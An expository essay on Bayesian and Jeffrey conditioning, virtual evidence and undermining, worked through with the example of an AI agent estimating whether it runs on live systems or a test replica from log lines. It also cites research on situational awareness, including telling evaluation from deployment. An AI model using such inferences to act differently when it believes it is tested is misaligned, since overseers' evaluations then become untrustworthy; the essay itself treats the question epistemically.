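# How an AI system should revise its beliefs about its own situation when evidence is uncertain or unexpected

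## The question, and how Bayesian conditioning answers it

An AI system that works as an agent, issuing commands to other software over hours or days, acts partly on beliefs about its own situation. It may assume that the current year is the year its training data ended, or mistake a test environment for a real one or vice versa. Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a reasoner should believe things and how evidence should change the strength of those beliefs. Its standard rule for revising beliefs is Bayesian conditioning, which has its roots in a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes. The rule gives clear answers when certain assumptions hold, but those assumptions tend to fail when the evidence is about one's own situation.

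### What an agent can be unsure of about itself

The date is the plainest example of something an AI system can be uncertain about in its own situation. A language model's training data stop at some point, and nothing inside the model changes as the months pass, so without a clock it has to infer the date from the text it receives. It also has to infer from that text whether its surroundings are live or simulated, which is difficult because a good simulator sends the same text as the real system would. An operator can also restart the program from a saved state or run several copies on identical inputs, and the copies may have no memory of this. The system can also be uncertain about how its developers trained it and how reliable its readings and reasoning are.

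Researchers call much of this situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides it into five levels: recognising that one is an AI, telling evaluation from deployment, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour and errors. No level is specifically about the date or the existence of copies, though both matter to an agent that keeps a schedule or shares its work with copies of itself.

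How well current models do this is unsettled. The test set *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a task in which a model must judge from cues in a text whether it is in training, under evaluation or in deployment. But the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as the most contested of any property it covers, partly because a model that recognises a public benchmark may only have memorised it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which models described themselves well in social and cultural terms but struggled with questions about their own competence. The subject here is what a model should believe given its evidence, rather than what it does believe.

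Many of these beliefs are self-locating, meaning that they concern who, where or when one is. A full description of the world from outside could leave them unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates them with two stories from 1979. In John Perry's, a professor believes all along that a meeting starts at noon, but stays in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now. In David Lewis's, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis accounted for such cases by describing beliefs with centred worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a centred world adds a person and a time within it, like a "you are here" arrow on a map. Believing that it is noon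 then means ruling out every centred world whose time is not noon.

Software agents can be in much the same position as Lewis's gods. Suppose an operator runs five identical copies of an agent, one connected to live systems and four to replicas. Each copy could know the whole arrangement and still not know which copy it is. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (Milano, 2018) describes how Joseph Halpern and collaborators used centred worlds for distributed systems. A world is one possible run of the system, and the centre represents what a component knows at some point in that run, though the component may not know which point it is. Milano also finds that probabilities can be assigned to centred worlds without changing the mathematics; problems arise only when those probabilities are updated.

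### The log line

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Credences in a set of exclusive alternatives that cover every possibility must sum to 1, and the credence in "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, is the sum of the two. A conditional credence, written P(H given E), is the credence in H on the supposition that E is true. Where P(E) is above zero,

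P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Bayesian conditioning turns this supposition into a policy. On learning E for certain, and nothing else, replace each credence P(H) by P(H given E).

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.2 to its commands reaching live systems and 0.8 to their reaching a test replica. It might have got the 0.2 from its record of past jobs, or by spreading its credence evenly over the five copies above. (Whether rationality requires an even spread is disputed, and Milano rejects the general principle.) The agent is about to read a line in a log. The line reads "production" with probability 0.9 if the system is live, and with probability 0.3 if it is a test, because replicas often imitate live systems. Multiplying each credence by the probability of each log result gives the probabilities of the four possible combinations.

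| | Line reads "production" | Line reads something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Test | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

When the line reads "production", the agent conditions in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. It first sets its credences in the two "something else" possibilities to zero. It then divides the remaining two credences by their total, 0.42, so that they sum to 1. Its credence in being live becomes 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. Rescaling keeps the ratio between the remaining credences at 18 to 24. This is justified because the line was certain to read "production" under both possibilities, so seeing it gives the agent no reason to change the ratio.

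The same calculation is shorter in odds. Odds are the ratio of the credence in a hypothesis to the credence in its rival, here 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 0.9/0.3, or 3. It multiplies the odds:

(1 : 4) × 3 = 3 : 4, and 3/(3 + 4) is about 0.43.

After the log line, a test is still more likely than "live", because the evidence favours "live" three to one but the agent started at four to one in favour of a test. An agent that attended only to the 0.9 would have concluded that it was almost certainly live.

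The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the replica copied its logs word for word from the live system, both likelihoods would be 0.9, the Bayes factor would be 1, and the agent should keep its probability of being in the live system at 0.2 however many such lines it read. With the original figures, a second line that also read "production" would multiply the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 4, or a probability of about 0.69, if the two lines were independent given whether the system is live. If both lines were printed from the same configuration file, they would not be independent, and the second would add no evidence.

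The rule does not determine the starting credence of 0.2. An agent that began at even odds would move to 3 to 1, or 0.75, on the same line. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly when there is no reason to favour one alternative. Conditioning does not settle this dispute, which matters a good deal for an agent with little history to go on.

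### Why condition at all

A long-standing argument for conditioning is that an agent with any other fixed plan for revising its beliefs will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *Conditionalization*, an entry written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, credits the construction of these bets to David Lewis. The log line gives a simple example. Suppose the agent plans to set its probability to 0.6 on reading "production", where conditioning gives 0.43, and a bookmaker knows the plan.

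Before the log opens, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for $42.86 that pays $100 if the system is live. The sale is void if the line reads anything but "production". The agent considers the price fair because its credence in "live" given "production" is 0.4286. It also buys a small ticket from the bookmaker, at the fair price of $7.20, that pays $17.14 if the line reads "production". If "production" appears, the agent's credence in "live" becomes 0.6, so it pays $60 for a $100 ticket on the system being live. The two $100 tickets cancel, leaving the agent down $17.14. The small ticket's payout covers that, but the agent has still lost the $7.20 it paid for that ticket. If anything else appears, the first sale is void and the small ticket is worthless, so the agent again loses $7.20. No set of bets like this can guarantee a loss for an agent that plans to condition.

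Losing money is a practical fault, and some philosophers want a reason for conditioning that concerns belief itself. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave one in 2006. They considered measures of accuracy under which an agent with any given credences expects those credences to score better than any others. Under any such measure, an agent judging by its present credences expects the plan to condition to score best. Squared error, where lower is better, is one such measure. If the agent doesn't read the log, its expected squared error about being live is 0.16. If it reads the log and conditions, the expected error falls to about 0.122. If it reads the log and jumps to 0.6 on seeing "production", but otherwise conditions, the expected error is about 0.135.

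These arguments establish somewhat less than their reputation suggests. They directly support only planning to condition, and a further premise is needed to show that the agent should follow the plan once the evidence is in. They also assume that the plan names a single response to each observation. *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) drops this assumption and gives the example of a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credences are 60% for Panama City, 20% for Pensacola, and 15% and 5% for two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditioning gives 75% and 25%. Her plan instead allows either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, with a similar choice if she learns that it hit outside Florida. No bookmaker can exploit this plan, because her starting credences are a weighted average of the credences it allows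 her to end up with. The accuracy argument can exclude such plans, but only on one of two ways of scoring a plan that leaves its response open. For an agent with one definite response to each input, the case for planning to condition is strong.

Conditioning also requires an agent's present credence to equal its expected future credence. Before opening the log, the agent has a 0.42 chance of ending with credence 0.4286 that it is live, and a 0.58 chance of ending with credence 0.02/0.58, or about 0.034. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2, its starting credence. So an agent cannot expect reading a log to make it more confident, on average, that it is live. If it does expect that, it should already be more confident. Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger form in 1984, the Reflection Principle: on the supposition that one's future credence in a claim will be x, one's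 present credence in it should be x.

Both forms assume that the future self's memory and reasoning will be intact. In William Talbott's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diner is sure that she is eating spaghetti tonight and equally sure that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate. Her future credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will be low, but that gives her no reason to lower her present credence. An agent whose operator clears its working memory every night is in the same position every day.

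### What the rule takes for granted

The log-line calculation rests on five assumptions, and each of the cases to come breaks at least one of them.

1. Every possibility is already on the list. The agent divided its credence between "live" and "test". If the truth is something else, say a test replica with one forgotten connection to the internet, no log line can lead it there, because zeroing and rescaling only move credence among possibilities that the agent already had.

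2. The observation becomes certain. After the update, the agent's credence that the line read "production" is 1. A smudged or half-transmitted line leaves it short of that, and the usual repair is Jeffrey conditioning, which lets evidence shift credences without making anything certain.

3. The agent knows what it might have observed. The figures 0.9 and 0.3 describe a process that prints lines. If a person chose which line to show the agent, and would have shown a different one had the first choice read "test", the word on the screen is the same and the right Bayes factor is not.

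4. The agent keeps track of time. Conditioning never lowers a credence of 1. As *Conditionalization* points out, someone who is certain on Thursday that "today is Thursday" would have to remain certain of it on Friday. Memory loss makes matters worse, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a sleeper wakes without knowing whether she has woken before.

5. The calculation works. Probability theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, which leaves no room for an agent to doubt its own arithmetic or to learn by thinking. Yet in 1915 Einstein rightly became more confident in general relativity on working out that it implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He had made no new observation.

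Philosophers disagree about how often these assumptions hold. Lewis assumed that in every learning situation the learner becomes certain of one proposition from a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, and already had an opinion about each of them. Pettigrew lists van Fraassen, Miriam Schoenfield and Jonathan Weisberg among those who deny that the possible pieces of evidence always exclude one another. He proposes as common ground that the conditions hold at least sometimes, as when someone steps on a digital scale or asks an expert a yes-or-no question. An agent reading a clean log line from a source it understands is in much the same position. Richard Jeffrey objected to requiring certainty, because a glance in poor light can change what someone believes without making any proposition certain.

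## A cloth seen by candlelight: evidence that never becomes certain

In his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey describes someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, the observer has credence 0.3 that it is green, 0.3 that it is blue and 0.4 that it is violet. The cloth looks green, but in that light it could be blue or, much less probably, violet, so the credences change to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The observer can't condition on any colour, because none has become certain. Yet the observer has learned something, and it ought to affect other beliefs.

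One of those beliefs is about whether the cloth will sell the next day. The observer gives a violet cloth a 0.8 chance of selling, and a green or blue one a 0.4 chance.

| | Green | Blue | Violet | Credence in a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale, given the colour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Credence before the glance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Credence after the glance | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

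The credence in a sale is the average of the three chances, weighted by the credences in the colours. Before the glance it is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.28 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42. The observer is less confident of a sale because violet, the colour that sells best, now looks unlikely. Using a change in some credences to update the others in this way is called Jeffrey conditioning.

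### Deriving the rule from rigidity

Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones, and let D1, D2 and D3 be the three colours. They form a partition, a list of alternatives of which exactly one is true. For any hypothesis H, the laws of probability require that

Q(H) = Q(H given D1) Q(D1) + Q(H given D2) Q(D2) + Q(H given D3) Q(D3).

The glance supplies the new credences in the colours, but it does not supply the new conditional credences. Jeffrey fills that gap with rigidity, the condition that the experience changes the credences of the alternatives but no credence conditional on one of them. Each Q(H given D) then equals the old P(H given D), and the equation becomes

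Q(H) = P(H given D1) Q(D1) + P(H given D2) Q(D2) + P(H given D3) Q(D3).

Jeffrey gives this derivation in *Probability*, a chapter of an online text. If Q(D1) is 1, the other terms vanish and the formula reduces to Q(H) = P(H given D1), which is Bayesian conditioning. He also proves that Bayesian conditioning is equivalent to certainty and rigidity together. So the standard rule already depends on rigidity, though its users seldom mention this.

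Being certain of a proposition is not enough to justify conditioning on it alone, as Jeffrey shows with a bag of jelly beans. Half the green beans are lime and half are mint, and they feel the same. Someone draws a bean and sees for certain that it is green. Conditioning on "green" gives mint a credence of 1/2. But the person also sees the exact shade, and knows that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, so the right credence is 2/3. If the person had instead learned the color from a reliable informant's telegram that said only "green", 1/2 would have been correct.

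The word "rigidity" comes from mechanics. In *Decision*, a later chapter of the same text, Jeffrey compares fixed conditional credences to machine rods, which engineers often treat as perfectly stiff so that a push at one end reaches the other unchanged. Real rods bend under enough force. Jeffrey likewise expects rigidity to hold only under normal conditions of use, and he compares its limits to a bridge's load limit.

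With the cloth, rigidity means that the glance affects the chance of a sale only through the colour. Suppose the candle also shows a tear. Even a cloth known to be violet would then have less than a 0.8 chance of selling, and the figure of 0.42 would be too high. The observer could fix this with a finer partition of six alternatives, such as "violet and torn". But a partition can always be made finer. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *Radical Probabilism* (2020) that any change of credences that does not raise one from zero counts as Jeffrey conditioning on a fine enough partition. The formula by itself therefore rules out almost no changes. A user of the rule makes a real commitment only by naming a partition and claiming that the experience directly changed no other credences.

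The calculation also makes no use of the old credences in the alternatives. In Jeffrey's example, a pathologist examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour and arrives at credences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in three diagnoses. The chances of surviving five years on those diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so her credence in survival is about 0.68. She can use the rule even if her opinions before the examination were vague or she had none. But the rule provides no way to check whether she gave any earlier opinions their proper weight in reaching the new ones.

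### The strict Bayesian reply

A strict Bayesian would answer that the story leaves out what the observer learned, which is that a particular visual impression occurred. The observer can condition on that impression even while doubting the colour of the cloth, the quality of the light and the health of their own eyes. The only other thing they need is an estimate of how likely the impression was under each colour.

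Suppose the probabilities are 0.56 if the cloth is green, 0.20 if it is blue and 0.03 if it is violet. Multiplying by the old credences gives 0.168, 0.060 and 0.012, which add up to 0.24. Dividing by that total gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Ordinary conditioning on something certain therefore gives the same figures as Jeffrey's.

This reply also accounts for rigidity, which Jeffrey has to assume. If the impression is connected with tomorrow's sale only through the colour, then someone who knew the colour would learn nothing more about the sale from the impression, so the old conditional credences don't change. If the candle also shows a tear, the impression is connected with the sale through the tear as well, and a model that includes the tear will give the right answer even if no one notices that rigidity has failed. The strict Bayesian can also explain why the credence in green should rise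 to 0.7 and not to 0.9, whereas Jeffrey takes the 0.7 as given.

Jeffrey's answer was that people can rarely say what the certain fact is. In *Decision* he recalls walking down Broadway with his wife and seeing a man who turned out to be David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. Police and cameramen were there, and an election was coming. The man shook their hands, and someone gave them Dinkins badges. By the end they had no doubt who he was. But they could not have listed the sensations that had persuaded them, let alone said how probable each one would be if the man was the mayor. Even the facts they could put into words, such as that the people in uniform were police, were uncertain, since those people might all have been actors.

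The story shows only that people cannot describe their evidence in full, which is less than Jeffrey wanted to establish. A full description could still exist that they have no access to. A computer that stores every image from its camera does have an exact record of what came in. The second half of the difficulty is harder to resolve, because even with a perfect recording of that morning on Broadway, nobody could say how probable those exact sights and sounds were if the man was the mayor, or if he was an actor.

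### Ratios in place of credences

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, which are networks of linked probabilities, proposed a way to avoid most of that work. His method, virtual evidence, enters an uncertain observation as the ratios between the likelihoods, without describing the observation itself. As with the log line, only those ratios affect the result, so 0.28, 0.10 and 0.015 would have given the same answer as 0.56, 0.20 and 0.03.

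To find the ratios for the candlelight case, divide each new credence by the old one:

0.70/0.30 : 0.25/0.30 : 0.05/0.40 = 56 : 20 : 3.

The way the cloth looked was 2.8 times as likely if it was green as if it was blue, and nearly 19 times as likely if it was green as if it was violet. That last figure is higher than the 14 to 1 ratio between the new credences in green and violet, because violet had a higher credence than green before the glance.

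So the two methods agree on the cloth, and either can reproduce any result of the other. But they can give different results when one agent passes the evidence to another. Suppose a signal moves one agent's credence in a claim from 0.2 to 0.5. Its odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, so the signal has a Bayes factor of 4. A second agent starts at 0.5 and receives the same signal. Its odds should go from 1:1 to 4:1, a credence of 0.8. If it had instead adopted the first agent's new credence, it would have stayed at 0.5. A third agent that started at 0.8 would have dropped to 0.5, even though the signal favours the claim. With the Bayes factor, it rises to about 0.94.

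The mathematician Carl Wagner concludes that two people learn the same thing when they apply the same Bayes factors, not when they arrive at the same credences. He argues that this also resolves a common worry about Jeffrey conditioning, that its results can depend on the order the evidence arrives in.

Demski recommends that people exchange ratios for the same reason, and gives the example of an artefact that may have been made by aliens. A metallurgist runs tests and judges the results four times as likely if the object came from Earth as if it did not. An anthropologist judges its style half as likely if it came from Earth. Multiplied together, their ratios favour an earthly origin by 2 to 1. An owner who already favoured an earthly origin by 3 to 1 should move to 6 to 1, even without understanding the chemistry or art history. Multiplying is valid only if the two judgements are independent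 of each other and of what the owner already knew. Demski admits that independence is hard to define for evidence that nobody has described.

### What "80% sure" means

In practice people seldom report ratios. They say that they are 80% sure, which could mean either of two things. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, distinguish a report of what someone believes "all things considered" from a report of what the new evidence supports with "nothing else considered". In their example, Mary and Bill have been invited to a party, and if Mary goes, Bill almost certainly will not. Mary is very well dressed, so the hosts expect her to come and Bill to stay at home. Then a friend has a strong hunch that Bill is coming. If the friend knows nothing about Mary, the hunch is new evidence that roughly balances the dress, and the hosts again have no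 idea who will come. If the friend has already taken Mary's dress and the couple's history into account, the hosts should replace their own conclusion with the friend's. They should then expect Bill, and infer that Mary is going somewhere else.

The gap between the two readings can be large. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, works through a test for a disease that one person in a hundred has. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and for 5% of people without it. A clear positive result would raise the probability of disease to about 15%, and a clear negative would lower it to about 0.1%. But someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey conditioning takes 0.8 as the new credence in a positive result and averages the two probabilities with that weight: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1% is about 12%. Pearl's method treats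 what the person saw as four times as likely if the result is positive as if it is negative, and gives about 3%.

The difference arises because positive results are rare. Before anyone looked, the probability of one was just under 6%. For the glance to raise that to 80%, it must have had a Bayes factor of about 64. On Pearl's reading the factor is only 4, which raises the credence in a positive result to about 20%. The same words can therefore describe either a good look at the test or a poor one. With the cloth, this ambiguity would have mattered little because the colours started out almost equally probable. Entering 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 as ratios gives a credence in a sale of 0.43 instead of 0.42.

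Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey conditioning is suited to correcting one's beliefs after a surprise and Pearl's method to improving them with further information, but concedes that this is vague. It is hard to apply to the test, where someone squinting at a strip of paper could be doing either. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, draw a more usable distinction. As Jacobs quotes them, Jeffrey's input describes the effect of the evidence on a person's beliefs once accepted, so it depends on what that person believed before, while Pearl's input describes only the strength of the evidence. Jacobs objects that an input cannot always be defined by its effect. Someone who came away with the figure of 12% and used it to predict a test result would expect a positive about 15% of the time, not 80%. The 15% is correct as a prediction about a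 new test on the same patient, but the credence about the strip in the dark is still 80%. For someone holding a report, Chan and Darwiche's distinction raises the useful question of whether the number already includes what was known beforehand.

This question comes up constantly in software. Suppose the agent from the log-line example reads its log from a blurred screenshot, and an image classifier gives 0.8 for the word "production". The agent's prior credence that the line would read "production" was 0.42. If it adopts 0.8 as its new credence, its credence in being live becomes 0.35. But the classifier had no information about this agent's situation, and its 0.8 reflects how common the word was in its training images. If half of those images showed "production", and the classifier's figures are accurate for images of that kind, then 0.8 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4, and the credence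 in being live should be 0.33. If only one training image in ten showed the word, the classifier went from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 4 to 1, which is a Bayes factor of 36. The credence in being live should then be 0.41, nearly as high as the 0.43 that a perfectly clear line would justify.

### Whether an AI needs certain observations

Jeffrey called his wider position radical probabilism, and the view he opposed dogmatic probabilism. Demski's essay breaks the dogmatic view into five assumptions:

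1. A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. At any one time those beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give the agent reason to change them. Demski calls this empiricism.
4. Once the agent has observed something, its credence in it is 1. This is dogmatism of perception.
5. Observing something leaves the credences conditional on it unchanged, which is rigidity.

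Giving up only dogmatism of perception leads to Jeffrey conditioning. Radical probabilism also gives up empiricism and rigidity. An agent may then change its mind without observing anything, for instance after thinking for longer, and almost any change can be rational.

That seems to conflict with the betting argument for conditioning, but the bookmaker in the log-line example knew in advance that the agent would jump to 0.6. Demski argues that a fair bookmaker should know no more than the agent does. If the agent cannot predict its own response, neither can the bookmaker, who therefore cannot set up the bets. So the argument shows only that an agent's foreseeable changes of belief must be rigid. Demski calls the other kind fluid, and gives the example of someone who is shown a convincing proof that P = NP, a famous open claim in computer science, and would not know what to think without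 studying it carefully. Some constraints still apply. For example, the agent's present credence must equal its expected future credence, because a bookmaker who knows only the agent's expectation can exploit any gap between the two.

Demski wrote the essay with AI design in mind, and presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Dogmatic Probabilist and an imagined Richard Jeffrey. The dogmatist would never deliberately build an AI with uncertain observations. A camera or its cable can be faulty, but at some point definite bits enter the main system, which can treat them as certain and reason about what caused them. Engineers should handle faults inside the main system, which they can do by running each calculation on several machines and comparing the answers. The imagined Jeffrey replies that this checking is then part of the system's reasoning. It might work better if each result came with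 a degree of confidence, so that the system could repeat a calculation when a lot depended on it. The dogmatist still prefers a clean boundary, and adds that Jeffrey has not shown how to build a system without one. A camera outputs likelihood ratios only if somebody has designed it to, and then the boundary is at the camera.

Readers of the essay pressed the same objection in the comments. One proposed that an AI should condition on the fact that its inference algorithm received a particular message. The likelihoods can then account for anything that might have gone wrong on the way, including faults in the sensors and in memory. Elsewhere in the dialogue, the imagined Jeffrey answers that every stage of perception is noisy, so any certainty would be lost as soon as one part of the brain passed it to the next. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that the machinery that performs the update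 must have a boundary somewhere, and that if messages degrade after crossing it, the machine is no longer performing Bayesian updates. Demski replied that Jeffrey's idea of doing without the boundary was attractive, but that Jeffrey did not seem to have shown how.

The commenter is right about this. Any program that revises numbers has to receive its input in some definite form, and an input of "56 : 20 : 3" is as definite as a photograph. But this barely weakens Demski's argument. A system that is certain which bits arrived can't learn anything about the world from them until it also has probabilities for those bits under each hypothesis, and the boundary does not supply those probabilities. Demski made a related point about a way to seemingly reconcile the two sides, since one can always invent an event called "the evidence that moved me from 0.3 to 0.7" and say that the agent conditioned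 on it. Every update then becomes Bayesian, but only because someone first worked out the answer without using Bayes' theorem and then chose the likelihoods to fit.

Demski sides with Jeffrey because of how agents learn from their own reasoning, rather than from their senses. An agent may run a quick check on a large number and conclude that it is very probably prime. The agent has received no new sensor data, and it had no likelihoods prepared for the outcome of its own reasoning. In the dialogue, the dogmatist admits to having no fully Bayesian treatment of such cases. Demski's alternative is a worked-out theory called logical induction, and Demski told the commenter that the examples about alarms and telephone calls were merely illustrations by comparison. Demski was surprised that Jeffrey had reached radical probabilism without this motive. So even Demski, who defends Jeffrey, does not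 claim that the strict Bayesian approach fails for ordinary sensors.

### Why Jeffrey did not make his rule compulsory

Jeffrey meant his more general rule to be optional. *Probability* presents his formula as a method that is available if rigidity holds, which is for the person concerned to judge. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey treats Bayesian conditioning in the same way. It is the right way to update on a proposition when one has come to believe it fully and its relevance to everything else is unchanged. *The kinematics of belief and desire*, which extends his methods to changes of preference, describes belief change, on Jeffrey's picture, as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind rather than a mechanical output.

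Pearl's discussion of virtual evidence reads as an attack on Jeffrey, but Demski notes that Jeffrey himself used likelihood ratios when he wanted the order of the evidence not to matter. This was consistent with his view, because he had never held that new credences were the only proper form of input.

This freedom is harder to accept in a machine. We can trust a person, up to a point, to make up their mind sensibly, but someone has to program how an agent responds. Demski's radical probabilist would trust the result of more thinking but not the effects of a mind-altering pill. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski conceded that it did not, and called it a sensible interpretation of them. The theory as it stands therefore contains no test for distinguishing an agent that has thought again from one whose memory has been corrupted.

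### What each approach costs

A strict Bayesian needs a model of the whole channel through which evidence arrives. For the candlelit cloth, that means probabilities for every impression the observer might have had under each colour, allowing for the flame, the dye and the observer's eyesight. The commenter considered this a modest requirement, because adding one more source of noise changes a model only in degree. That is fair for a single camera whose faults an engineer has measured, but less convincing for an agent whose model has to cover its own memory and the programs that feed it text. The commenter granted Demski's further point that the usual guarantees of Bayesian learning require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, and that no agent can hold a complete model of a world that includes the agent itself.

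Jeffrey's approach avoids that work because its inputs need no stated origin. If two observers with the same prior credences look at the same cloth in the same light, and one ends at 0.7 for green and the other at 0.1, both have followed his rule, and nothing in it shows which of them responded badly. The approach may also save less work than it appears to. *Updating Probabilities* finds few non-trivial cases in which an agent can safely apply Jeffrey conditioning to its hypotheses alone, without modelling how its observations arise.

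Sometimes only Jeffrey's approach is practical. Jacobs borrows an example from Franz Dietrich, Christian List and Richard Bradley. Ann is thinking of hiring Bob, and her credence that he is competent is 0.5. She writes to ask whether he has relevant experience, having worked out that a yes should raise her credence to 0.8. His reply is in poor English. Ann had not considered that possibility and has no likelihoods for it, but she has to take it into account somehow, so she lowers her credence to 0.125. When she reads on and finds that he does have the experience, her credence rises to 4/11, or about 0.36. Ann could not have planned for everything she might notice about a letter, though a strict Bayesian would say, perhaps rightly, that she should have had a view in advance about the quality of his English.

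Virtual evidence takes less work to specify than a full model and is easier to check than a bare credence. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, reports that if the pieces of virtual evidence an agent might receive form a partition, the agent can never expect to be worse off for taking free evidence into account by Pearl's method. This result assumes much less about the agent than the corresponding result for Jeffrey conditioning. When an AI system combines reports from several sensors or from other agents, likelihood ratios are usually the best way to pass the evidence along. But someone still has to estimate the ratios, and an observer who later doubts the candlelight will need to know that 56 : 20 : 3 came from looking at the cloth by it.

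## A red bean under red light: when the source of a reading comes into doubt

Someone takes a bean from a bag, sees that it looks red, and becomes fairly confident that it is red. Then they notice that the lamp overhead has a red tint. Most beans would look red under that lamp, so the bean's appearance no longer gives any reason to think it is red. The tint isn't evidence that the bean is some other colour either, so the person's confidence should return to what it was before they looked. This is undermining, in which a belief weakens because its source turns out to be unreliable. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey conditioning cannot account for it.

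### Why the news about the lamp has no effect

Suppose that, before looking, the person has credence 0.5 that the bean is red and 0.2 that the light is tinted, and regards the two as independent. A red bean looks red with probability 0.9 in either light. A bean of another colour looks red with probability 0.1 in normal light and 0.9 in tinted light.

| | Red, normal light | Red, tinted light | Not red, normal light | Not red, tinted light |
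|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the look | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| After conditioning on the look | 0.621 | 0.155 | 0.069 | 0.155 |
| After Jeffrey conditioning on colour | 0.621 | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.045 |

A strict Bayesian conditions on the fact that the bean looks red, which had a probability of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.58. The probability that the bean looks red and is red was 0.45, so the credence in red rises to 0.45/0.58, or 0.776. Learning that the light is tinted then rules out the two normal-light columns. The remaining two have equal probabilities of 0.09, so the credence in red returns to 0.5.

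Someone using Jeffrey conditioning might take 0.776 as the new credence that the bean is red and split it four to one between untinted and tinted light, the same ratio as before. They would split the remaining 0.224 the same way. This gives a credence of 0.155 to a red bean under tinted light and 0.045 to a bean of another color under tinted light, so when they learn that the light is tinted, their credence in red is still 0.776.

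Changing the numbers would not help. Write R for "the bean is red", T for "the light is tinted", P for the credences before the look and Q for those after it. Independence means that P(T given R) and P(T given not R) both equal P(T). Rigidity carries these conditional credences over unchanged, so Q(T given R) and Q(T given not R) also equal P(T), and therefore so does their average, Q(T). Then

Q(R given T) = Q(T given R) × Q(R) / Q(T) = P(T) × Q(R) / P(T) = Q(R).

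If the lighting was irrelevant to the bean's colour before the observer looked, it stays irrelevant afterwards. The assumption that the two start out independent is hard to fault. *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* (Gallow, 2014) gives a version of the case in which a die roll determines the lighting and a coin toss determines the colour.

The table also shows that the error arises only when the bean is not red, since the two methods agree about red beans. If the bean looks red but isn't, the most likely explanation is a tinted lamp, and conditioning on the look shifts credence toward a tint in that case. It also raises the overall credence in a tint from 0.2 to 0.31. Jeffrey conditioning on colour makes neither change.

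An agent can have the same problem when its status monitor reports that a backup has finished. If the agent records only a higher credence that the backup exists, and later learns that the monitor has been faulty all week, it has no record linking that credence to the monitor and so no basis for lowering it.

Konek argues in *The Art of Learning* that almost every experience has potential underminers of this kind, because some condition could always have made the observer's judgement unreliable. If that is right, rigidity almost never holds for the alternatives a person would naturally choose, such as the possible colours of a bean.

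### When the order of the evidence matters

A second peculiarity of Jeffrey conditioning, connected with the first, is that the result can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose one look at the bean sets the credence in red to 0.8 and a second look sets it to 0.6. The final credence is 0.6. If the same two inputs arrive in the opposite order, it is 0.8, because each new set of credences on a single partition replaces the last.

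Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers stand for. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective by Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, pointed out that swapping the inputs does not swap the experiences. A look that takes someone from 0.8 down to 0.6 is evidence against red, while one that takes someone from 0.5 up to 0.6 is evidence for it, so nobody should expect the two looks to have the same effect. The difference is therefore harmless if each number is the observer's view after taking everything so far into account.

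Letting the latest number replace earlier ones is a fault if each number is a separate report. Suppose two image classifiers examine the same bean and return 0.8 and 0.6, and a program enters each figure as its new credence. The program ends up with the figure from whichever classifier finishes last, and the other figure has no effect. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022), a machine-learning paper, warns against applying Jeffrey's rule to incompatible inputs one after another and briefly suggests blending them into a single input instead.

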